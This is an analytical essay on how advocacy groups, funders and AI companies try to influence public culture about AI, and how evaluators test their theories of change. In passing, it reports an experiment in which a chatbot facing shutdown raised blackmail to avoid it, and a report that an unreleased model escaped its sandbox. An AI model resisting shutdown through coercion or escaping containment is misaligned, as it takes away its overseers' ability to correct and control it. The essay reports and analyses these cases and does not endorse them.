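# How people try to influence public culture around AI, and how their theories of change are evaluated

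## What it means to influence public culture around AI

Public culture around AI consists of the beliefs, feelings, norms, stories and habits concerning AI that many people share and know they share. Campaigners, companies, funders, journalists and artists all try to change it, some to warn about the technology and some to promote it. They make videos, films and books, release products, stage demonstrations, and back one account of what AI is over another. Each effort rests on a theory of change, which is a claimed chain of causes from the work to an effect in the world, such as a new law or a safer system. Evaluating the effort means finding out which of those causal claims are true.

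### Culture, opinion, salience and behaviour

Sociologists distinguish public culture from what individuals have absorbed of it. In *Culture and Social Psychology*, Omar Lizardo counts institutions, codes and widely shared worldviews as public culture, and whatever individuals have absorbed and can use as personal culture. He illustrates the difference with an example adapted from the sociologist Ann Swidler. People who live far from their mothers call them on Mother's Day, even if they don't feel like it or find the holiday silly, because everyone knows how others would interpret failing to call. Lizardo thinks Swidler is too vague about how people absorb culture, but the example shows how a shared expectation can influence what people do even when they don't privately believe in it.

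An office can have a norm about AI even if nobody there privately objects to using it. For example, everyone might hide their use of chatbots because they assume the others would call it cheating.

Opinion is what a person thinks about a question. Rob Wiblin's *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) reports that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems a person thinks important. Wiblin, who wants the public to press governments for slower development, concedes that AI does not yet matter very much to most people who hold that opinion. A person can also care a great deal about AI but very little about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent loss of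 human control over the future) lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Behaviour may not match either opinion or salience. A teacher may tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, count it among her main worries, and still draft her lessons with a chatbot.

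Which of these a campaigner should try to change depends on what the public already knows and believes, and people on the same side disagree about that. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), told the Inquirer there is a "massive awareness gap with the public". If he is right, campaigners need to inform people. Wiblin thinks most people already agree. On his view, campaigners need to raise the issue's salience and let people see how many others share their opinion. He says automated accounts flood the social network X with posts in favour of racing ahead, though he does not know who pays for them. He asks ordinary people to post their real views so that journalists and policymakers stop mistaking the bots for the public. If that plan worked, it would change what people believe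 others think about AI, which is part of public culture, without changing the minds of those who posted.

### Theories of change

The term "theory of change" comes from attempts to evaluate American anti-poverty work in the 1990s. Private foundations were funding "comprehensive community initiatives", which tried to improve a poor district's schools, health care, social services and economy all at once. Evaluators of earlier programmes like these had counted results such as school attendance and unemployment, but had done little to examine the assumptions behind the programmes. The Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, ran a roundtable on the problem and published a book about it in 1995. In that book, Carol Weiss's *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* proposed that evaluators base their work on the "theories of change" behind each initiative. According to the Wallace Foundation's *Theory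 of change tool for strategic planning* (2023), Weiss reasoned that people who run complex programmes are typically unclear about how change will happen, so they give little attention to the early and midterm steps needed to reach a distant goal.

Weiss's own example is a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people. The idea is that if they are taught skills, they will find work. She breaks this into fifteen "micro-steps". Young people have to hear about the training, sign up and attend; the trainers have to be good; the trainees have to learn and then look for jobs; jobs with adequate pay have to exist nearby; and employers have to hire the trainees, who then have to stay. Any of these steps can fail, which is how Weiss explains why such schemes achieve so little. In the best cases, employment is perhaps 5 to 10 percent higher among participants than among people who did not take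 part. Even if nine in ten people made it through each of fifteen steps, only about one in five would reach the end.

Weiss also asks which explanations the sponsors have ruled out, perhaps without noticing. The sponsors of a training scheme assume that young people lack work because they lack skills and habits. If the local economy has no jobs, the scheme can do everything well and still fail. Miotti's and Wiblin's diagnoses differ in the same way, since a campaign to inform the public may carry out every step and change very little if the public already agrees with it. Weiss was modest about her method because evaluators had by then completed only a few large studies of this kind.

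A complete theory of change names the activity, the output, the outcome, the impact and the assumptions that connect them. Activities are what the project's staff do. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines outputs as the products and services that result from a project, outcomes as the short- and medium-term effects of those outputs, and impacts as the higher-level effects that follow, intended or not, good or bad. But the OECD also counts changes in people's knowledge as outputs, so outputs can overlap with outcomes. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024) reports that evaluators have no universal solution to this overlap and deal with it case by case.

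For media work such as a video, it makes sense to count the video itself as the output, a change in what its viewers believe or do as an outcome, and a change in the world beyond them, such as a new law, as the impact. The OECD describes outputs as things within the control of the team that produces them. A trainer with twenty people in a room has some control over whether they learn, but someone who uploads a video has almost none over whether its viewers do.

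*The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change*, Andrea Anderson's guide for the Aspen roundtable, explains how to build such a theory. Planners start from the long-term goal and work backwards, asking at each stage what must already be in place. Every item on the resulting map should be necessary for the goal, and together the items should be sufficient. Planners choose their activities only after giving each item an indicator that specifies who will change, by how much and by when. Anderson warns against "mega-outcomes" such as "improved family functioning", which sound good but give no way to tell whether they have happened. "Raising awareness of AI" has the same problem. A usable version would specify that the share of adults in the districts of a particular legislative committee's members who list AI among their three most important issues will double before the committee votes.

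### A video about AI risk, step by step

Suppose a small nonprofit wants a law requiring AI companies to let outside experts test their most powerful models before release. It decides to make a ten-minute video.

| Part | In the example | Assumptions behind the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Staff read the research, write and film a script, and pay a popular science channel to carry the result | The channel's audience includes constituents of the legislators who matter |
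| Output | The published video, ending with a call to action: a link for emailing one's legislator | People watch long enough to reach the argument, and follow it |
| Outcome: belief | Viewers come to think that companies test their models too little, and rank the issue higher than before | The change lasts, and viewers think that an email is worth sending |
| Outcome: action | Some viewers write to their legislator | The legislator's office notices, and the legislator's vote is still open |
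| Impact | The law passes, and testers catch a dangerous fault before release | |

Even the last row depends on the assumption that the testers will find the fault, which they could miss even if a law passes. Anderson's test of necessity is harder to meet, because a legislature might adopt the same rule without any emails, either after an accident or because a few officials had read a technical report.

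There is less evidence for the rows towards the bottom of the table. ControlAI can say exactly how far sponsoring established creators extended its reach. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. But a larger number in a higher row does not guarantee a better result in a lower one. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators about a video of his that had flopped. It covered an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot, facing shutdown, raised blackmail as a way to prevent it. Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to reach 10 million views. The new title plainly won more viewers, but view counts do not measure outcomes, such as whether those viewers came away with a truer picture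 of the experiment.

Laying out the steps also shows where people disagree. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, launched an advertisement against superintelligence. In *rcc's Shortform*, the forum user rcc (2026) objected that the advertisement appeals to feelings about human extinction, which everyone already thinks is bad, and then asks viewers to oppose superintelligence without explaining how it would lead to extinction. Another user replied that plenty of people already know the idea of AI killing everyone and distrust the companies. The two users made different assumptions about what viewers already know and think about AI, and a survey of likely viewers could help settle the disagreement.

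Opponents of a campaign also make claims about its impact, since impacts include harm that nobody intended. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among industry figures who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about a book that predicts extinction from AI. The post gives the charge some support, but showing that the rhetoric caused the attack requires the same sort of evidence as showing that a video caused a law to be passed.

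### Narrative change

Many funders and campaigners describe their aim as narrative change. *Narrative Change* (Han and Kalra, 2024) reviews how people in the field use the term. A story has characters, a setting and a plot, while a narrative is a pattern that runs through many stories and contains a belief about how the world works. For example, a film in which a computer attacks its crew is a story, and the idea that people build machines they cannot control is a narrative. Another narrative is that every new machine frightens people and then makes them richer. Narrative change is a change in the set of narratives that circulate in public discourse, or in how common each one is. Han and Kalra distinguish it from framing, the lens through which people interpret an event, and from short-term messaging, such as a well-timed slogan or meme.

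Under this definition, a campaign could change a narrative without changing anyone's beliefs, because the definition concerns which narratives circulate. A campaign could also succeed through volume alone, since an organisation that pays for a thousand videos on one theme has made that theme more common. To tell whether the narrative had spread further, an evaluator would have to exclude those videos and check whether people unconnected to the campaign had begun telling the story too. Han and Kalra found little literature on the stages by which narratives change across a society. The theoretical model they borrow implies that campaigners are more likely to succeed after a large disruptive event, when established accounts are already in dispute, but they do not test it.

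Some practitioners use the term "cultural strategy" for working through artists, entertainers and events. The Opportunity Agenda, a US group that advises campaigners on this work, tells them to treat a theory of change as a map that shows collaborators and funders how a project, such as a set of murals over three years, connects to a long-term vision. For one of its own campaigns, which supplied artwork and lesson plans to teachers during the pandemic, the group tracked email open rates, downloads and social media engagement. These figures measure how far the material spread, but not what pupils thought of it.

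### Who does the work

Groups that warn of catastrophe are the most visible campaigners. Besides ControlAI, Seismic and MIRI, they include the Future of Life Institute, which pays for videos about AI safety, and Palisade Research. Palisade's founder, Jeffrey Ladish, began by producing research for policymakers but came to think the field had too few people who could explain such findings to the public.

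Other groups care mainly about rights, fairness and power. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, ran a programme on AI for the public good from 2023 to 2025. *AI and the power of narratives*, Yasmin Ibison's introduction to the programme's essays, argues that claims that AI will either save or end the world leave most people afraid and powerless, and hide the technology's human and environmental costs. On this view, warnings about extinction are among the narratives that need to change. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that the fund has worked with 20 funders since 2020 to award €13.6 million to public-interest organisations in 27 countries, partly so that they can shape the debate about AI. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, told the Inquirer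 that large sums going to the camps for and against AI safety have polarised the field when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

AI companies and their investors shape public culture through their products and advertising, and some now also do so through politics. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump back super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. These committees accuse the AI safety community of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included two of that community's most influential donors. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' poor opinion of AI. Seismic's ranking of people's worries is some evidence against his claim, because extinction would probably rank higher if campaigners about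 it had turned the public against AI. However, a campaign could worsen the public's general view of AI without spreading its own particular fear.

Journalists, film-makers, musicians and online creators reach the largest audiences, but their views can differ from those of their sponsors. For example, ControlAI paid for an episode on science communicator Hank Green's channel, SciShow, and Green said afterwards that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

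These groups also form alliances with one another. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Hickok's centre, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Many of these allies do not share the fear of extinction, so if the coalition gets a law passed, it will be hard to credit any single group's message.

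### From elite institutions to mass audiences

For about a decade, the donors who worried most about AI catastrophe largely ignored the general public. The Inquirer recounts that they spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions that existential risk from AI was serious, which created a supply of people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Their theory of change was that a few well-placed people would make the important decisions. In 2025 and 2026, part of the movement began trying to reach mass audiences. The Future of Life Institute opened a digital media accelerator in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by the following spring. Other groups sponsored established YouTube channels or ran fellowships for creators. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026), a US nonprofit, announced three initiatives to mobilise creators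 and the music industry. The next month 80,000 Hours, an organisation better known for advising individuals on their careers, published Wiblin's list of things that millions of people can do.

Funding has shifted toward influencing the public less than discussion has. The accelerator's stated budget is $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, which is small compared with what donors spent on elite institutions. Vael Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots groups remain badly underfunded compared with the rest of the field, and that communications work may be too. Gates founded such a group and was appealing for donations, and so had a stake in the claim, but it is consistent with the one budget that is public.

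## How content, products and narratives are supposed to have an effect

The people who receive this money disagree about what a video is for. Michaël Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) replies to Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, who had ranked makers of AI safety videos by cost-effectiveness. Chen had suggested that a video can introduce people to the topic, persuade them to do something, or inform people who already work on it. Campaigners who want voters to pressure politicians have the further aim of making AI matter more to the public. Each aim needs a different audience and chain of events, so a video that serves one well may be useless for another.

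### Recruiting people and informing the field

Trazzi, who makes interviews and short clips about AI safety, expects them to have an effect mainly through viewers' careers. On this theory, someone first comes across the idea that AI is dangerous in a clip, then watches something longer, and is convinced after several more encounters. A link takes them to a careers adviser or an introductory course. They retrain, an AI safety organisation hires them, and their work makes some system safer than it would otherwise have been. 80,000 Hours follows this route in its video series AI in Context, which ends by pointing viewers to its website, to courses and to ControlAI. Robert Miles, who explains AI safety research on YouTube, links to 80,000 Hours' advisers from a career advice video.

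Trazzi doubts that one video is enough, and gives himself as an example. He first heard about AI 2027, a scenario in which humans lose control of AI within a few years, in a podcast interview with two of its authors. He then read the scenario while listening to the audio version, watched two dramatised videos of it and cut clips from interviews with one of the authors. He says he understood more each time. But Trazzi already worked in the field, and someone new to the subject who sees one clip may have no reason to look for another.

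He also suspects, from talking to viewers, that people who watch AI safety content on YouTube tend to subscribe to all the channels. If so, a new video on one channel mostly reaches people the others would have recruited anyway. This is the weakest point in the recruitment theory. Its defenders have to show that a viewer became an AI safety researcher and that they would otherwise have done something else.

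Informing specialists takes fewer steps. A researcher has an idea, a podcast host asks good questions about it, and an engineer or official who hears the conversation does something differently at work. Trazzi credits technical podcasts, including his own, The Inside View, with this effect. A few hundred listeners could be enough if they are the right ones. This theory assumes that specialists need the podcast, which is doubtful because they can read the original paper and tend to hear about important results from colleagues. A podcast still helps if it reaches them sooner or gets them to take seriously something they had only skimmed.

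Trazzi joins these purposes into one pipeline. It starts with people "hunting for gold", who come up with ideas worth spreading, such as those in AI 2027. Amplifiers then pass the ideas on to larger and less expert audiences. Podcasters interview the originators, short clips repeat the best parts of the podcasts, and technical explainers such as Miles's make the ideas easier to follow. Trazzi most wants viewers who go from a clip back towards the source and eventually into a job. He concludes that evaluators should compare podcasts with podcasts and clips with clips, and look for the stage that is holding back the rest.

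He also proposes a formula for what a piece of content is worth:

value = views × Qa × Qf × Qm × (successful calls to action ÷ views) × Qn × Qo

Qa, Qf and Qm come from Chen and Abramovitch and stand for the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message and the message's alignment with the evaluator's aims. Trazzi adds Qn, which is higher for kinds of content in short supply, and Qo, which is higher for original work. The two "views" terms cancel, so the formula counts completed actions, weighted by quality. A video with no call to action scores zero, even if it prepares many people to respond to a later one. Trazzi partly concedes this when he writes that some content may be only the first step in a career change that takes years.

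He rewards originality because he thinks a fresh treatment changes minds more than another version of a familiar one. He predicts that someone who watches five videos about AI 2027 and watches *Writing Doom*, a short film with an original screenplay by Suzy Shepherd, once will be affected much more by the film than by the average one of the five videos. He has no measurements to support this, and it fits poorly with his own experience of learning about AI 2027 through repetition.

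### Emails, protest and salience

ControlAI has the most direct theory of political action. It offers a tool for emailing political representatives and pays creators to mention it. In May 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations released a video about how sending such an email takes 17 seconds. Trazzi reports that it led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. ControlAI's collaboration with the channel Rational Animations got about 18 times as many views, but people at both organisations told Trazzi that it led to far fewer emails. He thinks Siliconversations did better because sending the email was the entire point of its video. The channel was also fairly obscure at the time, and its viewers may already have been unusually keen.

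A politician's office then has to notice the emails and take them as a sign of what constituents think, not just the product of a tool. The most likely problem is that each office receives too few. If all 2,000 emails had gone to the US Congress, its 535 members would have received fewer than four each on average. A creator with a following in one important district might achieve more with far fewer viewers.

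Supporters of Wiblin's plan to raise the salience of AI want politicians to expect that voters will punish inaction. The plan does not depend on any one vote. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, which a member of the research group Social Change Lab wrote in June 2025, gives the fullest version of the theory. In this account, people who are separately angry about lost jobs, wrongful arrests or deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of a person) come to see a single problem, and a shocking event brings them together. Leaders with a good story and organisations with money keep them going, the news covers them, and politicians respond if the political system is open to change. The article's example is the climate movement. Greta Thunberg's protest outside the Swedish parliament in 2018 grew into student strikes in many countries, and the UK Parliament adopted the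 language of a "climate emergency" after Extinction Rebellion disrupted central London in 2019.

In 2025 the Social Change Lab author thought that the public lacked a shared grievance, because people liked their chatbots more than they feared AI. By late 2026 Wiblin could assume the opposite. A shocking event may also have occurred. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes a series of hacks that attackers carried out, or may have carried out, with AI. However, a shock does not determine which policy follows. Legislators could respond to a wave of AI-assisted hacking by spending more on computer security and doing nothing about superintelligence. Campaigners who try to raise salience have to assume that the public will focus on their own remedy, and they have little control over whether it does.

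A shocking event is also easy to find in hindsight. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams, a Black man whom a facial recognition system had misidentified. The Waging Nonviolence article describes his arrest as the rallying point that helped activists force cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before the arrest.

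### Gradual release

Companies can change public culture by releasing a product that people get used to, without persuading anyone. OpenAI calls its theory of how this should go "iterative deployment."

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, abuse and spam. It released a much smaller model and argued that the delay would give AI researchers more time to discuss the implications of such systems. In May it adopted a procedure called staged release, which was meant to give people time to assess each model, discuss it and measure its effects before the next one came out. It published a version with 345 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), about three times as many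 as the first release, and shared the two largest versions only with partners working to prepare society for such models.

OpenAI came to value releasing its models as a source of information. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company learned far more from deploying its models than it could have from research alone, partly because people often misused them in ways other than those it had most feared. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) describes how OpenAI expects releases to affect society. (OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that is generally smarter than humans.) It expects that as it releases a series of increasingly powerful systems, the public and its institutions will come to understand them and experience their benefits and harms at first hand. The economy will adjust, governments will regulate, and people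 will work out together what they want from AI while the stakes are still fairly low.

In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the theory and called it one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out. Altman now considers the fear about GPT-2 misplaced. He also puts more weight on defence than the earlier statements did, and wants society to prepare countermeasures against new pathogens and use AI to secure important software. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* compares AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies built things like seatbelts around it. The comparison is less reassuring than OpenAI intends, because Americans had been buying mass-produced cars for more than half a century before federal law required seatbelts in new ones.

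The theory works only if AI improves in small steps. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, if AGI were to arrive in a single jump, developers would have to treat today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. OpenAI believes instead that AGI is one point in a continuous series of systems, and that developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

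Even small steps may not give the public time to adapt, because a company always has a model before its customers do. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, gives as reasons for concern a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model might cross OpenAI's own "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Nobody outside the company could have adapted to a model they had never used. Of the assumptions behind iterative deployment, the one that people will have time to adapt seems most likely to fail, and it can fail even if OpenAI keeps every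 public release modest. Staged release also gives the public only as much time as rivals allow. OpenAI admitted in 2019 that other researchers were able to reproduce GPT-2.

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Landymore reports that Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grow. This partly reverses the order in iterative deployment, where society adapts to whatever OpenAI releases next, because the next system would have to wait until people are ready for it. Downes (2026) dismissed the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He may be too harsh, because a limit that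 moves can still bind, but only if somebody other than the developer decides when to move it. The two principles do not specify who that would be.

OpenAI also earns money from the releases that its theory recommends. It wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that more use of AI would generally do good and that it wanted to promote that use. A rise in the number of users is not evidence that society is adapting, because it would happen whether or not anyone had become wiser. Stronger evidence would be that people got better at recognising fabricated text, or that governments wrote rules before a harm occurred. OpenAI said it would change course if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for example if releases helped malicious actors too much or sped up an unsafe race, but it gave no figure for how much would be too much.

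### Demonstrations

Advocates can use the same products to alarm people. CivAI, a nonprofit founded in 2023, lets audiences interact with AI to show them what it can do, and has given more than 100 briefings to civil society groups and government bodies. Its founders, the software engineers Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, gather what they can find about a participant online, such as on LinkedIn, and use publicly available tools to produce a scam email aimed at that person, a clone of their voice or a fake picture of them. Government Technology reports that the risk can affect people more strongly when the voice or face is their own than when they see headlines about deepfakes of celebrities. Hansen made the same point to a journalist who had agreed to be a target, as described in the Hermiston Herald's *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo*.

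On this theory, an official who has seen their own face in a fake understands the technology better than one who has read a report about it. The official then makes better decisions, and eventually the public holds developers responsible for the harm their products cause. CivAI's *Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats* sums up the reasoning as "Seeing Is Believing".

Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes the best-documented case. In Sacramento in May 2025, CivAI showed California legislative staff scam emails, deepfakes and invented news stories, including one about polling stations closing on election day because of threats. State assembly member Josh Lowenthal, who let CivAI use his likeness, called the clones "strikingly accurate" and the presentation a wake-up call, and said that regulation was falling far behind. Michael Moore, who is responsible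 for information security at the Arizona secretary of state's office, gave the demonstration to election officials in all 15 Arizona counties, and many more of them told him that they now understood.

These reactions support the first step, from seeing to feeling that one understands, but they are weaker evidence for the later steps. Lowenthal was a technology entrepreneur who already sat on the assembly's privacy committee and had volunteered to take part, so he was probably more receptive than most of his colleagues. Twenty-five states had passed laws on election deepfakes by then, so a new law after a CivAI briefing would not show that the briefing had caused it.

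The step most likely to fail is getting from a vivid example to a sound view of AI as a whole. A cloned voice shows that cloning voices is easy, but not how often criminals do it or whether deepfakes matter more than bioweapons or lost jobs. A legislator who has watched a deepfake may want a law only about deepfakes. CivAI has broadened its range with a demonstration on biological attacks and, more recently, work with lawmakers on AI surveillance. To prevent misuse, it shows its cyberattack demonstrations only to organisations it approves, so the public does not see some of the most alarming material.

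In 2025 Hansen and Hiregowdara did not pitch policies to lawmakers, and Hiregowdara said he only wanted decisions to reflect the technology as it is, not "some outdated impression of it". By August 2026 CivAI was arguing in the Wall Street Journal for policies on powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Officials who trusted CivAI as a neutral teacher may now trust it less.

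Sage, another nonprofit, applies similar reasoning to the general public. Its website AI Digest publishes interactive explanations of what AI systems can do. In its AI Village, which opened in 2025, anyone can watch several AI agents pursue an open-ended goal, such as raising money for charity, using their own computers and a shared chat room. Viewers see the agents make silly mistakes, which makes the exhibition more honest than one that shows only successes. But people who saw an agent struggle with a web form in 2025 may have been reassured, and AI has improved a great deal since. Hiregowdara's worry about outdated impressions therefore applies to demonstrations too, unless people come back to see new ones.

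### Products as examples

Some organisations hope to change what people expect from AI by building a better version of it. The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser, spent much of 2019 developing a theory of how this could work. Its *Introduction to the Theory of Change* sets the long-term goal that "consumer technology enriches the lives of human beings". Four medium-term outcomes are supposed to lead there: the people who build AI increasingly use trustworthy methods; early adopters take up trustworthy products; consumers choose such products and demand them where none exist; and governments use new and existing laws to make the industry more trustworthy.

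Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla's Theory of Change* breaks these down into sixteen shorter-term results. For example, investors support alternative business models, regulators get the data they need to examine products, and engineers with training in trustworthy AI are in demand. Another is that the work of artists and journalists helps people understand, imagine and criticise what trustworthy AI would look like. A short film can therefore be part of the same plan as a piece of open-source software, because it helps people to want the software.

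Mozilla cites its own history as a precedent. In the early 2000s, Microsoft dominated access to the web through its browser, Internet Explorer. As Mozilla tells it, regulators restrained Microsoft, open-source developers built Firefox around common web standards, other developers adopted those standards, and consumers switched to modern browsers and the new web applications that ran on them. Mozilla argues that all of this was necessary, and that AI will likewise need progress in all of these areas.

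But people who switched to Firefox could see that it was a better browser. Whether an AI product treats their data well or discriminates against other users is much harder to see, so the assumption that consumers will recognise trustworthy AI and prefer it is the one most likely to fail. Mozilla recognises part of this problem, since its sixteen results include transparency as a product feature and consumers who can use information about trustworthiness. Firefox's gains also didn't last. A few years later, Google's Chrome took over Internet Explorer's dominant position, and Firefox now has a small share of the market.

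The theory would be hard to evaluate even if everything went well. Mozilla says no single organisation could do all this work, so nobody could credit Mozilla with the result. A goal like enriching people's lives is also what Anderson calls a mega-outcome, although some of the sixteen nearer results are specific enough to measure.

### Narratives and stories

Campaigners for public-interest AI in Europe often blame their defeats on widely held assumptions. The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping the AI debate* traces these assumptions to the press. Research supported by the fund found that technology companies' representatives dominate media coverage of AI and that the usual framing serves the industry. People come to believe that regulation stifles innovation, that AI is inevitable progress and that it can "solve" national security. The fund thinks these beliefs can be an insurmountable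 obstacle for advocates of legal protections, and any law they do win may not last unless the beliefs change too. The fund's remedy is to pay public-interest groups to tell a different story.

The fund gives two examples of stories that bring power to the people who tell them. Elon Musk attracted investors with talk of making life multiplanetary, and Anthropic's valuation rose sharply while it warned that one of its models could upend whole nations' infrastructure. The second example suggests that warnings about AI don't always hurt the companies that build it.

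To find out what its grantees needed, the fund worked with Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, and the Future Narratives Lab on interviews, roundtables and a survey of European civil society groups. The groups were eager to work on narratives but lacked money and trained staff, and their short-term grants required results they could measure quickly. They thought their greatest handicap was that they had no positive vision for AI, because they had spent their time criticising harms, and that this bred fatalism. The fund has since opened a €2 million programme on data centres, jobs and young people.

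This is good evidence of what advocates believe, but weaker evidence that a belief in inevitability blocks laws, because people who have lost a legislative fight are not the best judges of why they lost. Legislatures have also passed AI laws while these narratives were widespread. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and that same year California's governor signed at least 17 AI bills, according to Pluribus News, though he vetoed the best-known safety bill. If the narratives have an effect, they may weaken laws or stop the most ambitious ones. The fund's account would be stronger if someone showed that legislators who believe in inevitability vote differently from colleagues with the same party and donors.

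The MacArthur Foundation's *Affirmative Futures*, a guide for American advocates of "technology justice", explains how to build a rival narrative. It advises advocates to start from a "doorway", an issue people already care about, such as the surveillance of pupils in schools, and lead them to a "pathway", a broad solution that puts responsibility on institutions. Messages should open with what people want, such as a good education for every child, before turning to technology. Like Ibison, the guide rejects claims that AI will bring salvation or doom. Its reason is that such claims make AI's development look inevitable, when in fact companies plan it for profit. A ControlAI campaigner would object that a warning of doom can be a reason to stop developing AI.

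The guide also tells advocates not to repeat their opponents' phrases, even to rebut them, because the phrases stick in people's minds regardless. But if the European fund is right that the industry's representatives dominate the news, the phrases will stick anyway and go unanswered. Advocates who follow the guide have to assume that they can spread their own story widely enough to compete, which is the step their lack of money makes least likely.

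Many people's first ideas about AI came from fiction. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for a life free of work, but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that machines will gratify their every desire, but fear that humans will then have no need for one another. They also hope that AI will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn on them. In each pair, the hope becomes the fear when people lose control.

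Cave and Dihal argue that these expectations can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate AI, even when they have little to do with the real technology. That requires readers to apply the pattern in the stories to real machines, and then to build, buy or vote differently because of it. A survey of books and films can show which patterns exist, but not whether anyone has taken these further steps. Many people have enjoyed films about murderous robots and still used chatbots. Writers also need conflict, so fiction may contain more disaster than its readers expect from life. Still, the survey helps to explain why campaigners find it hard to replace the stories of salvation and doom. Both express the same old idea, so a campaigner who attacks one may remind people of the other.

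### What each approach requires of audiences, time and opponents

| Approach | Audience | Time | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | A few viewers change career who otherwise would not have | Years of training, before the important decisions | Do not hire the recruits to make AI more powerful |
| Emails to politicians | Many constituents act together | Days or weeks, while a decision is open | Do not organise a larger response |
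| Raising salience | Voters care about AI and keep caring | Until an election or a shock | Do not steer the concern towards a weaker remedy |
| Informing the field | Specialists hear something they would have missed | Before colleagues tell them | Matter little |
| Gradual release | Users learn from each model and governments act on it | Gaps between releases long enough to adapt | Do not release sooner |
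| Demonstrations | Officials generalise correctly from one example | Before the example is out of date | Do not stage equally vivid displays of AI's benefits |
| Exemplary products | Buyers can tell which products deserve trust | Before a rival becomes entrenched | Do not copy the label without the substance |
| Narratives | People outside the campaign take up the story | Many years | Cannot drown it out or adopt it for themselves |

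Much of the disagreement about methods comes from disagreement about timelines. If superintelligence is two years away, a student who sees a clip today will still be in training when superintelligence arrives, and a narrative that takes a decade to spread will be too late, so it makes sense to concentrate on emails, briefings and whatever else can affect the next few votes. Someone who expects the decisions about AI to stretch over thirty years should worry more, as the European fund does, that a hurried law will be repealed.

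The approaches also depend on one another in ways that their supporters seldom plan. ChatGPT prompted Hansen and Hiregowdara to found CivAI, and they build their demonstrations from tools that companies already sell. The MacArthur guide counts the promotion of ChatGPT as a doorway because it gave people a new tool and let them see its implications for themselves. OpenAI gives the same reason for releasing it. If a company kept its models private, it would do less to accustom the public to AI, but its critics would also have much less to show people.

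## Why these theories are hard to specify and test

Unlike most work on AI, Weiss's job-training scheme had a measure of success that everybody agreed on, which was whether a trainee had a job a year later. People who try to change public culture around AI often can't agree on an equivalent outcome. Even when they can, that outcome may take many years to appear and may have many other causes.

### Disputed goals and long delays

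These theories are hard to test partly because people can disagree about what counts as progress. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed people's abilities. A campaigner against superintelligence could count this as a partial victory because a leading developer had publicly accepted the idea of a limit, but Downes thought the proposal amounted to no limit at all. An evaluator has to decide whether the proposal was progress before asking whether campaigning led to it, and more data about public opinion won't help with that decision.

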